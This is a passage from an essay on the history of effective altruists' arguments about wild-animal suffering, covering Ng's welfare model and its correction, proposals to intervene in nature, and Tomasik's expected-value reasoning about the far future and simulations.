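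Suppose there are *n* failures for every success. Let *E* be the enjoyment of a success and *S* the suffering of a failure, and let *C*<sub>E</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub> be the resources each requires. Selection makes *E* + *S* as large as possible while total resource use, *C*<sub>E</sub> + *nC*<sub>S</sub>, stays fixed. At the maximum, the last unit of resources used for suffering must yield *n* times as much feeling as the last unit used for enjoyment. Because suffering uses resources in *n* failures for every success, each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He then argued from a diagram that the *n* failures together must still suffer more than the one success enjoys, and named this result the Buddhist Premise.

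The diagram misled him. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the last step does not follow, and that the outcome depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose a feeling's strength is its cost raised to some power below one, which satisfies all of Ng's assumptions. With 100 failures per success, his own equation then gives these results:

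| Feeling grows as cost to the power of | Suffering of one failure, as a share of one success's enjoyment | Suffering of all 100 failures, compared with that enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | one tenth | 10 times as much |
| 1/2 | one hundredth | equal |
| 3/4 | one millionth | one ten-thousandth as much |

Groff and Ng used the power of 3/4 as their counterexample and replaced Ng's condition with a stricter one. Ng had required the curve relating cost to feeling to be concave, meaning that it flattens as cost rises. Under the new condition, suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment if the square of that curve is also concave, which for powers means any power below one half. They found no biological evidence on whether real animals meet the condition, and concluded that evolutionary theory alone should leave people agnostic.

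The correction removes a proof of the fifth step, but it does not show that enjoyment predominates. It does not change the clutch sizes, the death rates, Ng's first argument, or his finding that each failure suffers less as failures become more common. That finding now looks like more than a minor qualification. In the model, losing more young can raise or lower a species' average welfare.

Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, since people's perception of many stimuli seems to follow one. For example, telling an 11-centimetre line from a 10-centimetre one is about as hard as telling a 110-centimetre line from a 100-centimetre one. On that curve, suffering tends to outweigh enjoyment in species with more intense experiences, while the reverse tends to hold in species with fainter ones. If intensity increases with brain size, tiny animals could be better off than large ones, the opposite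 of what Tomasik believed. Groff and Ng presented this as an illustration and warned that the curve might differ between large and small bodies.

The correction came four years after the period in which the group's priorities moved. Both the early essay and its 2015 journal version quote Ng's proposition as a finding. In 2019 Tomasik added a note about the error, saying he had not looked into it in depth. *How much do wild animals suffer?*, the forum post that announced the correction, suggested that many more people had been influenced by Ng's result than realized it.

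*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, warns that neither Ng's mathematics nor its correction is much evidence about happiness in nature. One reason, which Groff and Ng themselves give, is that their model may be the wrong one if feelings evolved mainly to focus an animal's attention or regulate its mood, and not to reward success.

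### Whether the newborn can feel

The bullfrog example assumed that every egg becomes an animal that can suffer, but many eggs never hatch, and some tadpoles may die before they feel anything. The conclusion can still hold if most eggs never produce a sentient tadpole, but not if almost none do. If one egg in ten produced one, 998 would die early, leaving nearly 800 units of net suffering in the same made-up units. If only one in a hundred did, 98 would die early, and the two splendid lives would outweigh their suffering.

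Tomasik's early essay raised the doubt about whether very young animals can suffer in one sentence and answered it with an expected-value argument. He later wrote a full section on the question, drawing on a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority. According to the report, young fish and amphibians are at risk of suffering once they can feed themselves. Striped bass, which lay nearly half a million eggs, start hunting tiny crustaceans a few days after hatching. Tomasik also cited a 2013 study of skink eggs. When researchers imitated a predator, the embryos hatched within seconds and sprinted an average of 40 centimetres.

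This is good evidence that newborn animals can act, but weaker evidence that they feel, since a sprint from the egg could be a reflex. Ng himself argued that consciousness is worth having only for animals that choose flexibly between responses, and he thought it debatable whether fish, amphibians and invertebrates do. He described frogs that snap at small moving objects but may starve among plenty of motionless insects, though he did not conclude that such animals are mindless, since people also do many things automatically. Tomasik wrote in his web essay that a "significant fraction" of the young may be conscious when they die, and changed this to a slightly more cautious "nontrivial" fraction in the journal article.

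### A painful death against a short life

Even a terrible death can be a small part of a life. A zebra that lives for twenty years spends about seven million minutes awake, and it may take six minutes to die. To outweigh a life that was otherwise mildly pleasant on average, those six minutes would have to be, minute for minute, more than a million times as bad as the rest was good.

Tomasik's best reply to the zebra example is that nearly all the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to animals that live briefly. His argument needed only that claim, so he could accept that long-lived animals may have lives worth living. If a tadpole dies on its third day after an hour in a beetle's jaws, it has lived about 71 hours before the attack, so the pain of dying outweighs its earlier pleasure if it is more than 71 times as intense. If the tadpole instead starves for the whole third day,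 the pain need only be more than twice as intense. He guessed that for many young insects the time before death is close to neutral, in which case any real pain in dying makes the whole life bad.

Tomasik's conclusion depends heavily on that guess, and he had little evidence for it. A young fish that feeds successfully for two days may enjoy it. Predators enjoy their meals too, although a fish that eats hundreds of larvae gets one stretch of pleasure for hundreds of deaths. Tomasik also acknowledged that a given injury may hurt short-lived animals less than long-lived ones, because they have less to lose from taking risks.

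His own test was whether he would trade places. He wrote that he would give up several years of life to avoid an average death in the wild, and that he would rather not exist than be born an insect. But a human's feelings about such a death are poor evidence of how an insect would feel. He also warned readers against assuming that animals feel what a human would, noting that a winter night that would torment a person in a sweatshirt may not trouble an animal with thick fur.

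Some readers asked why animals do not kill themselves if their lives are so bad. He replied that most animals probably do not understand death, that they have no painless way to kill themselves, and that the will to live is partly separate from enjoyment. Caged hens rarely kill themselves either, and few people take that as proof that the hens are content.

### Whether anyone can know the balance

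Ng held that welfare is real even though it is hard to measure, and he hoped that brain chemistry and studies of animals' choices would eventually give good estimates. Groff and Ng were less optimistic about current tools. Choice experiments mostly show which of two conditions an animal prefers, not how far either is above or below neutral. No single brain chemical measures pleasure either, since dopamine seems to regulate motivation and serotonin mood.

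Some advocates were much more certain than this justifies. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, called the predominance of suffering and other harms an unavoidable consequence of evolution where resources are scarce. Scarcity does guarantee that most of the young die, but it doesn't establish how much they suffer first, and Groff and Ng's model is compatible with suffering predominating or not.

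Tomasik's own claim was more modest. Replying to a critic on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he explained that "more suffering than happiness" was shorthand. He wanted to show that nature contains sources of suffering so large that even people who weigh suffering and happiness equally might judge it bad overall. He expected people to disagree even after learning more facts. The answer hardly affected his own priorities, because he gave suffering much more weight than happiness.

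*The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), a draft by two of his friends that Tomasik uploaded that February, leaves happiness out of its argument. It starts from the premise that wild animals experience most of the world's suffering. Because this premise is about where suffering occurs, the error in Ng's proof weakens it little, but it does depend on fish or insects being able to suffer. On the early figures, there were only about five wild birds and mammals for each farm animal, and a caged hen may be miserable for a year or more, whereas a sparrow caught by a hawk dies in minutes. Someone who doubts that fish and insects suffer could reasonably think that farms are the larger problem.

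## Whether anything could be done for wild animals

As soon as advocates raised the subject of wild-animal suffering, people objected that they saw no way to reduce it. The objection often came from people who agreed that nature contains most of the world's suffering.

### Singer's warning and Cowen's reply

In a published letter, Peter Singer (1973) considered whether people should stop lions from killing gazelles. He supposed this would mean eliminating the lions, perhaps by sterilizing them. He advised against it because people had a poor record of molding nature to their own aims and could not foresee the long-term effects of removing an animal that plays a role in its habitat. He thought interference would probably increase suffering, so "wildlife should be left alone". In a further passage, which Tomasik quoted to The Hoover Hog in 2008, Singer added that interfering would be right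 if people could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run.

In *Policing Nature* (2003), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that ignorance is a reason to leave nature alone. People already change water levels, fertilize soils and alter the climate, he argued, so they have to choose between kinds of interference. Some choices cost nothing because they only end a subsidy. For example, Florida had imported panthers from Texas and paid for breeding programs to save its own panthers from extinction, and rangers had brought wolves back to Yellowstone. Since a single eagle kills hundreds of animals in its lifetime, Cowen would have spent less on saving endangered carnivores and relaxed the rules against hunting them. He thought that shooting one tiger was unlikely to cause an ecological catastrophe, and that people who could not predict the effects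 of killing it could not predict the effects of sparing it either.

Cowen's reply is a sound objection to a rule of never interfering, but it does not show that his measures would help. A young vole that no eagle kills may still starve or die of disease, which could be a worse death. Cowen conceded that some predators benefit their prey by keeping numbers down, and said that people might then want to support those predators more. His principle therefore recommends opposite policies for different predators, and choosing between them requires the ecological knowledge that Singer said people lacked.

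Tomasik agreed with Cowen on the general point. In the current text of his essay, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, he adds that most past interventions were not meant to benefit wild animals, so their record is weak evidence about interventions that are. He suspects that many of them reduced suffering anyway, by destroying habitat. He also cites Matthew Clarke and Ng's assessment of an Australian government decision to cull starving kangaroos on an army base. He calls their analysis crude and theoretical, but thinks it shows that combining welfare economics and population ecology can produce useful conclusions.

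His own best example was a 2008 suggestion that animal charities pay farmers to switch to insecticides that kill faster and less painfully. He did not think this was the best use of money, but he thought it could compete with handing out leaflets about factory farming. Although he did not spell this out, if the same insects die either way, a quicker death is better whether or not their lives were good. Using less insecticide might not help, because heavy spraying may prevent suffering by keeping insect numbers down. He was very unsure whether organic farms were better or worse for insects.

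The same uncertainty affects everyday decisions. In January 2013 Tomasik wrote on Felicifia that one should probably waste paper towels, because cutting down forests might reduce suffering on balance, but turn off the lights, because global warming would probably increase insect numbers. He attached "very high uncertainty" to both answers.

He was more skeptical of ambitious proposals. When The Hoover Hog asked what could be done about insect suffering, he mentioned that some people had proposed redesigning ecosystems, but said he was unconvinced because living systems are complex and fragile. An early pamphlet on Reducing Suffering gives the human population as 6.7 billion, which dates it to about 2008. It rejects policing nature on the grounds that most of the animals are small, live in the oceans, and would be hard to help "even if we knew what 'helping' them would look like".

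### Pearce: change the predators

David Pearce thought that people would soon be able to control prey populations better than predators do. In BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators*, an essay he wrote in 2009 and updated until 2015, he described two options. One is to give carnivores long-acting contraceptives until they die out, and to use the same drugs more selectively on zebra and buffalo so that the herds do not outgrow their food. Managers of the Kruger National Park in South Africa had already used contraception on elephants as an alternative to shooting them. The other is to keep the lions, feed them meat grown from cells, and either alter their genes or fit them with brain implants that reward them for leaving other animals alone. Pearce took encouragement from Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted at least six baby oryx between 2002 and 2004 and defended them against leopards and other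 lions.

Fertility control gave Pearce an answer to Singer. In *Engineering Compassionate Ecosystems*, an interview with Dvorsky (2014), he admitted that a pain-free biosphere looks "ecologically illiterate" at first sight. If people fed starving herbivores through the winter, their numbers would explode and the ecosystem would collapse. He accepted that predators usefully keep herbivores in check, and asked whether intelligent agents could do the same with less pain. Contraception would reduce the surplus of young that makes early death so common in nature, whereas removing a predator only changes what kills them. He also thought the calculations would be manageable for large animals. Each level of a food web passes on only about a tenth of its energy, which limits the web to five or six levels, and only about 30,000 lions remained in Africa.

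Small animals, which the argument from numbers is about, are a much harder case. Rangers can treat elephants one at a time, but nobody can do that with cod, which produce a million young or more. Altering some cod to lay fewer eggs would not be enough, because they would leave fewer descendants than their neighbours and the change would die out. By 2014 Pearce thought gene drives offered a way around this problem. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does the animals no good. Pearce told Dvorsky that before CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, talk of helping animals beyond the vertebrates had sounded fanciful. He still expected the project to take centuries, mostly for social reasons.

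None of this gave a donor in 2009 much to fund. For the near term, Pearce asked for academic research programs, and for computer models that would search exhaustively for side effects before anyone intervened. Jeff McMahan later asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine ending predation with little harm to people, either by letting carnivores die out or by altering them genetically, according to Erler's *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?* The journal article *Nature without Suffering* (2024) defends turning predators into herbivores through "directed rapid evolution". It attributes 55 percent of deaths among land vertebrates to predation, and concedes that eradicating predation would have profound effects on ecosystems. Even ending all predation on land would leave the other 45 percent of those deaths and do nothing for fish.

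### Horta and Animal Ethics: start with what people already do

Oscar Horta, who helped to found the organisation Animal Ethics, began with interventions that already had public support. Conservationists had discussed reintroducing wolves to places such as Scotland to create an "ecology of fear". Where wolves are present, elk change their behaviour almost constantly to keep watch and leave themselves room to escape. In *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm*, Horta argued that people intervene in this way for human interests or environmental goals, and that no one who gives animals' interests equal weight could accept these reasons. He wanted people to change the aims of interventions they were going to make anyway.

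People also help wild animals on purpose. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, mention rescuing trapped animals, caring for orphaned and injured ones, saving them from natural disasters, and vaccinating them. They expect such work to do more good as people learn how to help some animals without harming others.

This approach needs no new technology and no agreement about whether life in nature is good on balance, since hardly anyone objects to freeing a trapped deer. But it mostly reaches animals large enough for people to find and treat. If food is scarce, saving one animal by vaccination may also cause another to starve. The approach therefore depends heavily on what rescuers and biologists learn, and on whether the public comes to believe that people can do something about suffering in nature.

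### Tomasik: persuade people whose descendants will have better tools

In his 2009 essay, Tomasik asked advocates to leave ecosystems alone for now. He agreed with Singer about quick fixes, and in the current text he says that nobody can yet solve the problem without risking disaster. But advocates could spread concern right away, and people who understood ecology better could act on it later. He compared the animal movement to a worm whose head points in the right direction while its body inches forward. The few people ready to think about nature could set the movement's course, while most of the public still had to be persuaded to care about animals at all.

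Tomasik hoped that future people would relieve suffering in nature, but he was more worried that they would copy it onto other planets or into computer simulations. Preventing that is much simpler than repairing an ecosystem. In January 2013 a friend objected that a movement would struggle if it could do little in the short term. Tomasik answered that his version of the cause mainly aimed to keep wild-animal suffering out of space and simulations, and that nobody needed more ecology to understand this: "Just don't do it!" Singer's warning is about rearranging existing ecosystems, so it does not count against this advice.

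On this plan, however, advocates would help animals only indirectly. An activist persuades a student or a philosopher, the idea spreads, and perhaps centuries later whoever can terraform a planet decides not to fill it with insects. The success of wild-animal advocacy therefore depends on who holds power in that future civilization and whether they share the advocates' concern. Whether values last that long is disputed.

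On 20 December 2012 Tomasik answered a friend who had asked which ways of spreading concern would make a difference in the long term. He wrote that if a single AI took over the world, influencing its values would matter most. He suggested reaching young people in mathematics and science, because they had fewer demands on their attention than AI developers and were more open to new ideas. If no AI took over, he wrote, spreading concern through society in general would work about as well.

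In an email two days later, he told friends that wild-animal suffering was the best thing to work on for the next few years. He called it "the most concrete of the possible things to work on" and thought it the least likely to fail, and the movement was already gaining momentum. Work on the suffering of artificial minds would have to start from nothing and might require a deep knowledge of neuroscience. The difficulty of intervening in nature explains why he looked to future people in 2009, but not why he later gave more of his attention to AI, since in 2012 he still considered wild animals the easier cause.

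### What supporters thought would get in the way

The most useful record of the practical obstacles is the Felicifia thread that spindoctor started in March 2010 to propose a lobby group for wild animals. Nearly everyone who replied already accepted the basic idea. A member called Arepo thought all utilitarians would agree in principle, but gave several reasons why the cause might not catch on: large interventions in nature had been notoriously unpredictable, few people cared about spiders, and many were fond of predators. Arepo added that wiping out predators would mean losing complex animals that people might have learned from.

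Arepo's last and most awkward point was that what supporters should aim for depends on whether life in nature is good or bad on balance. He judged it bad, and people who agreed might want to wipe out most non-human life once humans could manage without it, a solution he found very hard to accept. A campaign that asked people only to care about wild animals could also recruit people who judged life in nature good and might want to spread it across the universe.

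A Spanish member, Gee Joe, worried about the effect on vegetarianism. He argued that critics already used Singer's strangest-sounding opinions to dismiss what he said about poverty and farming, and could use wild animals the same way. He thought advocates should talk about nature much less often than about farms, where they could already do some good. spindoctor replied that concern for farm animals wouldn't necessarily grow into concern for wild ones. Future people might go on helping the animals in their care while treating nature as something to keep pristine, so somebody had to do the "spadework" well before the tools existed. spindoctor found the public's feelings encouraging. A koala that accepted water from a firefighter became famous around the world during the 2009 Australian bushfires, and a BBC program had treated a cameraman as a hero for breaking the rules to rescue a penguin.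 Arepo noted that all of spindoctor's examples were appealing animals.

When Tomasik joined the thread that April, he was more worried about other animal advocates. Many vegetarians believed that people ought not to interfere with nature, and he feared that vegetarian campaigns were spreading this belief. In August he posted comments from another forum, including "Nature does not need our help" and "Humans should just leave other animals alone". He had also met a man who agreed that wildlife suffers a great deal but still wanted humans to spread life through the universe, because he thought spreading life mattered more. Better information about animals would not have changed the man's mind, so supporters would have to persuade people about values as well as facts.

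Tomasik offered to work with spindoctor on a website or an organisation. In January 2013 he guessed how much money such a group could use. He thought that one employee on $25,000 a year would bring the highest returns, and that even a staff of 500 costing $15 million would compare well with Vegan Outreach. In April 2014 Daniel Dorado announced in the same thread that Animal Ethics had a website, where it planned to provide information, encourage debate and supply resources for animal advocates.

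Within months a member called Hedonic Treader complained that Animal Ethics did only advocacy. He thought people would make only small sacrifices for others, so charities should fund research that made doing good easier. He pointed out that someone who wanted people to have fewer children would hand out better contraceptives before paying for advertisements about chastity. Pearce similarly expected the world to stop slaughtering farm animals because of cheap cultured meat, with moral argument playing a modest part. Tomasik answered that research mostly helps in the short run, while a movement can respond to situations nobody foresaw. Hedonic Treader's argument seems better for animals alive today, and Tomasik's for the distant future, since researchers can't make it easier to solve a problem they haven't imagined. Tomasik's argument does, however, depend on the movement surviving until then.

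### Why Pearce and Horta did not turn to AI

In a 2021 Quora answer, later reprinted as *David Pearce on Longtermism*, Pearce accepted that people in the far future matter as much as people today. (Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better should be a priority.) But he objected to the assumption that computers will one day have experiences. A mind joins many separate processes into one experience, and he believes that no ordinary digital computer can do this, however fast it runs or complex its program. "Conscious Turing machines are a fantasy", he wrote, meaning digital computers in general. If he is right, the vast populations of happy or suffering digital beings that other people include in their calculations will never exist.

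Pearce compared the danger to the Spanish Inquisition. Torquemada's cruelty would have made sense if it had saved souls from eternal torment, but his beliefs about hell were false and his victims suffered for nothing. Pearce did not accuse longtermists of wanting to hurt anyone, but he feared that a digital paradise that could never arrive would distract them from suffering that exists now, including in the wild. His long-term plan was still to edit the genes that make suffering possible, since an inherited change could last indefinitely. "Genome reform is the only longterm(ist) solution to the problem of suffering", he wrote, unless biological life ended.

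Someone who accepted his argument about consciousness would have one less reason to work on AI, but could still think it very important who builds advanced AI and with what goals. A machine that feels nothing could take control of the future and fill planets with wildlife, or prevent anyone from carrying out the genetic reforms he wants.

Horta's case is different, because he accepts both the importance of the far future and the possibility of digital suffering. He and Rozas endorse a strong form of longtermism, on which improving the long-term future should be the highest priority. They recommend promoting concern for animals. They argue that relying on moral progress to solve the problem, and staying silent for that reason, is self-defeating, because such progress depends on people promoting that concern. Tomasik had given very similar advice in 2009.

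They discuss digital minds only in an endnote, where they say that creating such minds looks less feasible than making new kinds of animals by altering existing ones, but perhaps more achievable than building organisms from scratch. In the main text, they describe AI as a tool that could make animal farming more profitable and help to design new ways of exploiting animals. They do not say why they leave aside the question of who controls advanced AI. Their paper is about animals, and they may expect the risks they describe to come from human indifference, which advocates already know something about changing.

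### How the field has fared

The academic field that Pearce, Horta and Tomasik all wanted has begun to exist. When Cowen wrote in 2003, a thorough bibliography of animal rights did not mention intervening in nature, and by far the longest discussion he could find was in a book by the philosopher Steve Sapontzis. In 2019, advocates founded Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports scientific research on the welfare of wild animals. By 2024, Horta and Rozas could cite Kyle Johannsen's and Catia Faria's books on the ethics of wild-animal suffering, a 2021 paper arguing for welfare biology (the science of animal wellbeing that Ng had proposed), and an article in *Biological Reviews* on why measurements of wild animals' welfare need to account for age.

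Practical help has advanced much less. In 2024, the measures Horta and Rozas could point to were still rescue, care and vaccination, while genetically altering predators remained a proposal in journals. Researchers also don't know whether a typical wild animal's life is good or bad, which is what they most need to know.

The gap affects even well-understood changes. Horta and Rozas expect climate change to increase wild-animal suffering because it will make large cold regions more habitable, and the species best able to colonize them have many young that die early. They may be right about the numbers, but their conclusion depends on those lives being bad overall. So for large changes to ecosystems, Singer's warning still holds after half a century, although researchers have started to collect evidence that could one day answer it.

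Keeping wildlife on Earth has also turned out to be harder than Tomasik's advice suggested. In 2013 he was looking for a real decision to spread wildlife somewhere new, because he thought it would draw people to the cause. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions, crashed on the Moon. The tardigrades could not have thrived there. But Horta and Rozas point out that probes can't be completely sterilized, so they also carry microbes, some of which might survive elsewhere and eventually evolve into animals that can suffer.

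## Whether the size of the far future outweighs suffering today

Under Tomasik's plan for wild animals, advocates would give up helping animals alive now for a chance of influencing people centuries away. He examined that choice most fully in his essay *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?* (February 2015), using two charities he supported as examples. The Humane Slaughter Association reduces the pain of slaughter for millions of animals over the coming decades and does not aim at anything later. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) looked for ways to influence humanity's long-run future.

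He used "far-future work" to mean attempts to make the future more humane, not attempts to ensure that there is one. He left out protection against engineered diseases and asteroids because he feared that human survival would lead to space colonization. He treated AI differently because a rogue AI would probably colonize space too. He therefore thought that work on controlling AI mostly affects what kind of future there will be, and he found it reasonably likely that such work would reduce suffering.

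### The calculation

Suppose that the far future contains digital creatures equivalent to 10³⁸ humans, and that they exist for 10¹⁰ years. That makes 10⁴⁸ years of life. A near-term charity helps about a billion animals today and also has some faint effect on this future, if only by changing a few people's attitudes. Let *m* be the fraction of those 10⁴⁸ years that it can expect to improve. A far-future charity helps no animals today but is 1 percent better at improving the future. The good each one does is then:

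- Near-term charity: 10⁹ + *m* × 10⁴⁸
- Far-future charity: 0 + 1.01 × *m* × 10⁴⁸

The far-future charity's extra 1 percent is worth 0.01 × *m* × 10⁴⁸, or *m* × 10⁴⁶. This exceeds the billion animals whenever *m* is greater than 10⁹ ÷ 10⁴⁶, or 10⁻³⁷, a number far smaller than the probability of winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery four times in a row.

| Fraction of the future influenced (*m*) | Value of the extra 1 percent | Compared with a billion animals helped now |
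|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁶ | a thousand times less |
| 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁹ | equal |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | ten million times more |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁷ times more |

The units are rough because Tomasik added animals helped today to years of future life. This hardly matters, since counting each animal as a hundred years of life would raise the threshold only to 10⁻³⁵.

The 1 percent figure matters much more, because Tomasik assumed it. At the break-even point, the near-term charity does a hundred times as much good in the far future as it does now. If it had the 1 percent advantage instead, it would win by an equally large margin. The size of the future therefore makes the direct benefits to today's animals negligible in the comparison, but it does not determine which charity has the better long-run effects.

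Tomasik added that future civilizations might create infinite suffering. If the chance of that is above zero, any improvement in the odds of preventing it outweighs any finite consideration.

The argument that the far future matters more than suffering today can persuade even people who don't value creating happy people. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the best-known argument of this kind, appeals to the huge number of people who could live if humanity settled space, so it has most force for those who want them to exist. Someone who gives priority to suffering can be indifferent to whether they exist and still care how much they would suffer. *The asymmetry and the far future* makes a similar case about people who see no reason to create happy lives but do see reason to prevent miserable ones. With some plausible further premises, their views are similar in practice to negative utilitarianism,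 which gives them reason to accept that steering the long-run future is overwhelmingly important.

### Why the chance of influence might be small

Tomasik listed several reasons for making *m* very small:

- There may be no far future, or it may contain few sentient beings.
- It would be surprising if people alive now really held such a privileged position in the history of the galaxy.
- Evolutionary pressures or random events may cancel any change that people make now.
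- Future people may prevent most of the preventable suffering anyway.
- Even if none of this applies, people may not know which actions would make the future better.

The argument holds even if the answers are very pessimistic. If each of these doubts cut the chance of influence by a factor of a million, *m* would be 10⁻³⁰, still ten million times the break-even value.

The other doubts shrink a benefit toward zero, but a mistake about whether an effort helps or harms turns the benefit into a harm of the same astronomical size. Tomasik admitted that far-future efforts often have close to a 50 percent chance of doing harm, but he replied that a tiny edge is enough, even if intuition is right only 50.0000000001 percent of the time. If the possible benefit and harm are equal in size, that leaves a net advantage of two in a trillion, vastly more than 10⁻³⁷. His reply works only if people have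 such an edge, and he offered no evidence that they do.

### Karnofsky's objection to the method

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, objected to deciding by this kind of sum. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds one model, uses a best guess for each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and limits the weight of any uncertain one.

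Karnofsky imagined choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonization more likely. His sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccination twice, to allow for weak evidence and possible incompetence. The same thinker cuts the estimate for the research charity by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The research charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by multiplying by the population of a galaxy. Karnofsky's cluster thinker considers the same facts but chooses vaccination, because the space estimate is too uncertain to count for much. For this thinker, a weak argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts no more than a weak argument that it is ten times as promising.

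He gave several reasons for expecting better decisions this way. A conclusion that rests on a long chain of guesses fails if any one of them is wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had defended paying to have one's body frozen after death with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80 percent likely, but his conclusion would fail if the true probability of even one were one in 100,000. Successful forecasters combine several models and distrust any that differs wildly from the rest. He also argued that a drunk person who has worked out a brilliant reason to jump from a height should not act on it, however large the expected benefit.

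Karnofsky valued sequence thinking as a source of new ideas and thought the world needed more of it. He admitted that he had initially resisted some arguments, including those about global catastrophic risks, because he had not realized how much work had gone into them.

A month later, in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), he applied this to Bostrom's argument. He saw no obvious flaw in it, but it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that seemed largely speculative. He agreed that most of the good people do may come through future generations. But without clear opportunities to make an enormous difference, he thought people should do smaller amounts of good they can be confident about. Improvements such as the steam engine had come from people solving immediate problems, and he knew of few successes by people acting on theories about the far future.

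That record is weaker evidence than it seems, since few people have ever deliberately tried to improve the far future. Using it as evidence also assumes that human progress has been good for the long run. Tomasik questioned this in the comments, arguing that faster technology matters only if it makes the future better, which is much harder to show than its benefits over the next few decades. Someone who fears that a more capable humanity will spread suffering through space would not see the steam engine as an obvious success.

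The same exchange shows that interest in the far future could also draw people away from animals. Karnofsky wrote that he would probably be far more interested in animal welfare if he cared only about the present. Jacy Anthis replied that campaigns for animals also change social values, which could affect vast numbers of non-human beings later. Karnofsky agreed in principle but thought empowering people could lead to other benefits in more ways.

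Tomasik took the objection to the method seriously. He thought that if the far-future argument was wrong, the most likely reason was that maximizing expected value over tiny chances of huge benefits is a poor way to choose. Cluster thinking stops the size of the future from settling the question, but it does not favor the short term, and some of its rules of thumb favor looking ahead. Most people neglect distant generations, so easy opportunities may remain. People also tend to feel nearly as satisfied by helping a few individuals as by helping many, which biases them toward small and certain benefits.

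### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for letting a minute chance of an enormous payoff override everything else. Tomasik had become a Christian because of such an argument, Pascal's wager. By 2015 he had found that this reasoning made his conclusions flip back and forth, because each new far-fetched possibility could outweigh the last. One remedy he considered was to adopt rules that stop fringe possibilities from dominating. The other was to avoid acting rashly on any of them and to build the knowledge and institutions that would let wiser people examine them. He preferred the second and kept the first as a "guard rail". His preferred remedy favored the kind of work he was already doing, since FRI existed to study such questions.

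Assigning lower probabilities to larger claims is one way to try to avoid fanaticism, but it can require people to dismiss strong evidence. Suppose a stranger says he has magical powers and will save a googolplex of lives (a one followed by a googol of zeros) in return for five dollars. Most people would refuse to pay. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to explaining this refusal by the size of the claim. Anyone who gives the claim a probability below one in a googolplex would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after seeing him work a miracle, because no ordinary evidence could overcome such low odds.

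Tomasik later pointed out that the argument about the far future is a much milder case. Humanity might well colonize space, whereas nobody has reason to think that the stranger has magical powers. The tiny number in Tomasik's calculation represents how little one charity could change the outcome. People also accept having little influence when they vote in a national election, though they at least know that the votes will be counted and what their vote supports.

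### A penalty that grows with the future

Anthropic reasoning concerns what people can infer from their own position as observers. If a few billion people now control the fate of 10³⁸ others, almost everyone who ever lives will be among the controlled. People who seem to belong to the tiny controlling group therefore have some reason to suspect they are mistaken. Suppose this suspicion grows in proportion to the future population *N*, so that the chance of really having such influence is *k*/*N*, where *k* is a constant. The expected number of beings helped is then *N* × *k*/*N* = *k*, however large the future population is.

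Hanson had proposed a penalty like this as an answer to the magical stranger, and Tomasik considered it the strongest objection that accepted expected-value reasoning. But he pointed out that people can't be certain the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the future. Common sense suggests that people on Earth really could affect what happens in this part of the universe for billions of years, and the far future would still dominate unless one put the chance that common sense is right below about 10⁻³⁰. He conceded that this reply also relied on a small probability of a vast effect, and thought such calculations might stop being useful at that point.

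He went further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). He wrote it after the group's priorities had moved, but from ideas he had begun to develop in 2013 and 2014. It builds on Bostrom's suggestion that advanced civilizations may run many simulations of earlier ones, in which case most people who seem to live on Earth today are simulated. Most of these simulations would probably be short, since long ones take more computing power. If so, helping animals this decade helps them in every copy of Earth, whereas an attempt to improve the next billion years can succeed only on the real one. A larger future would also have more computers to run simulations on, so the benefits of both actions grow with its size.

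On his simplified model, far-future work beats near-term work by a factor of about *T* × *D* ÷ *F*, which does not depend on the size of the future. His rough guesses were:

- *T* = 10,000. A unit of future experience matters this much more on average, mainly because some simulated beings may have extremely intense feelings.
- *D* = 1/1,000. This allows a factor of ten for uncertainty about whether an action will help, and a hundred because later generations may undo it.
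- *F* = 1/1,000,000. This is the share of all future experience that takes place in simulations of planets about to colonize space.

These guesses give 10 ÷ 0.000001, or ten million to one in favor of the far future, rather than the 10³⁰ to one that a naive comparison of populations might give. The result depends heavily on the guesses. If future experience were no more intense than today's (*T* = 1) and 1 percent of it took place in such simulations, the ratio would be ten to one in favor of near-term help. Tomasik expected more careful analysis to favor the far future, but thought it was too early to be sure.

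In that essay he recalled that from about 2006 to about 2013 he probably believed near-term effects were negligible next to the far future, except for their influence on it. He therefore held this extreme view while writing his best-known work on wild animals, and began to give it up around the time he founded FRI. This is further evidence that the size of the future was not the reason he turned to AI.

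### What near-term charities do to the future

In the calculation, both charities have some effect on the far future, which limits how far apart they can be. Effective altruists called such indirect effects flow-through effects. The *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) records a phone discussion of them that August among Karnofsky, Shulman, Wiblin, the researcher Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Beckstead.

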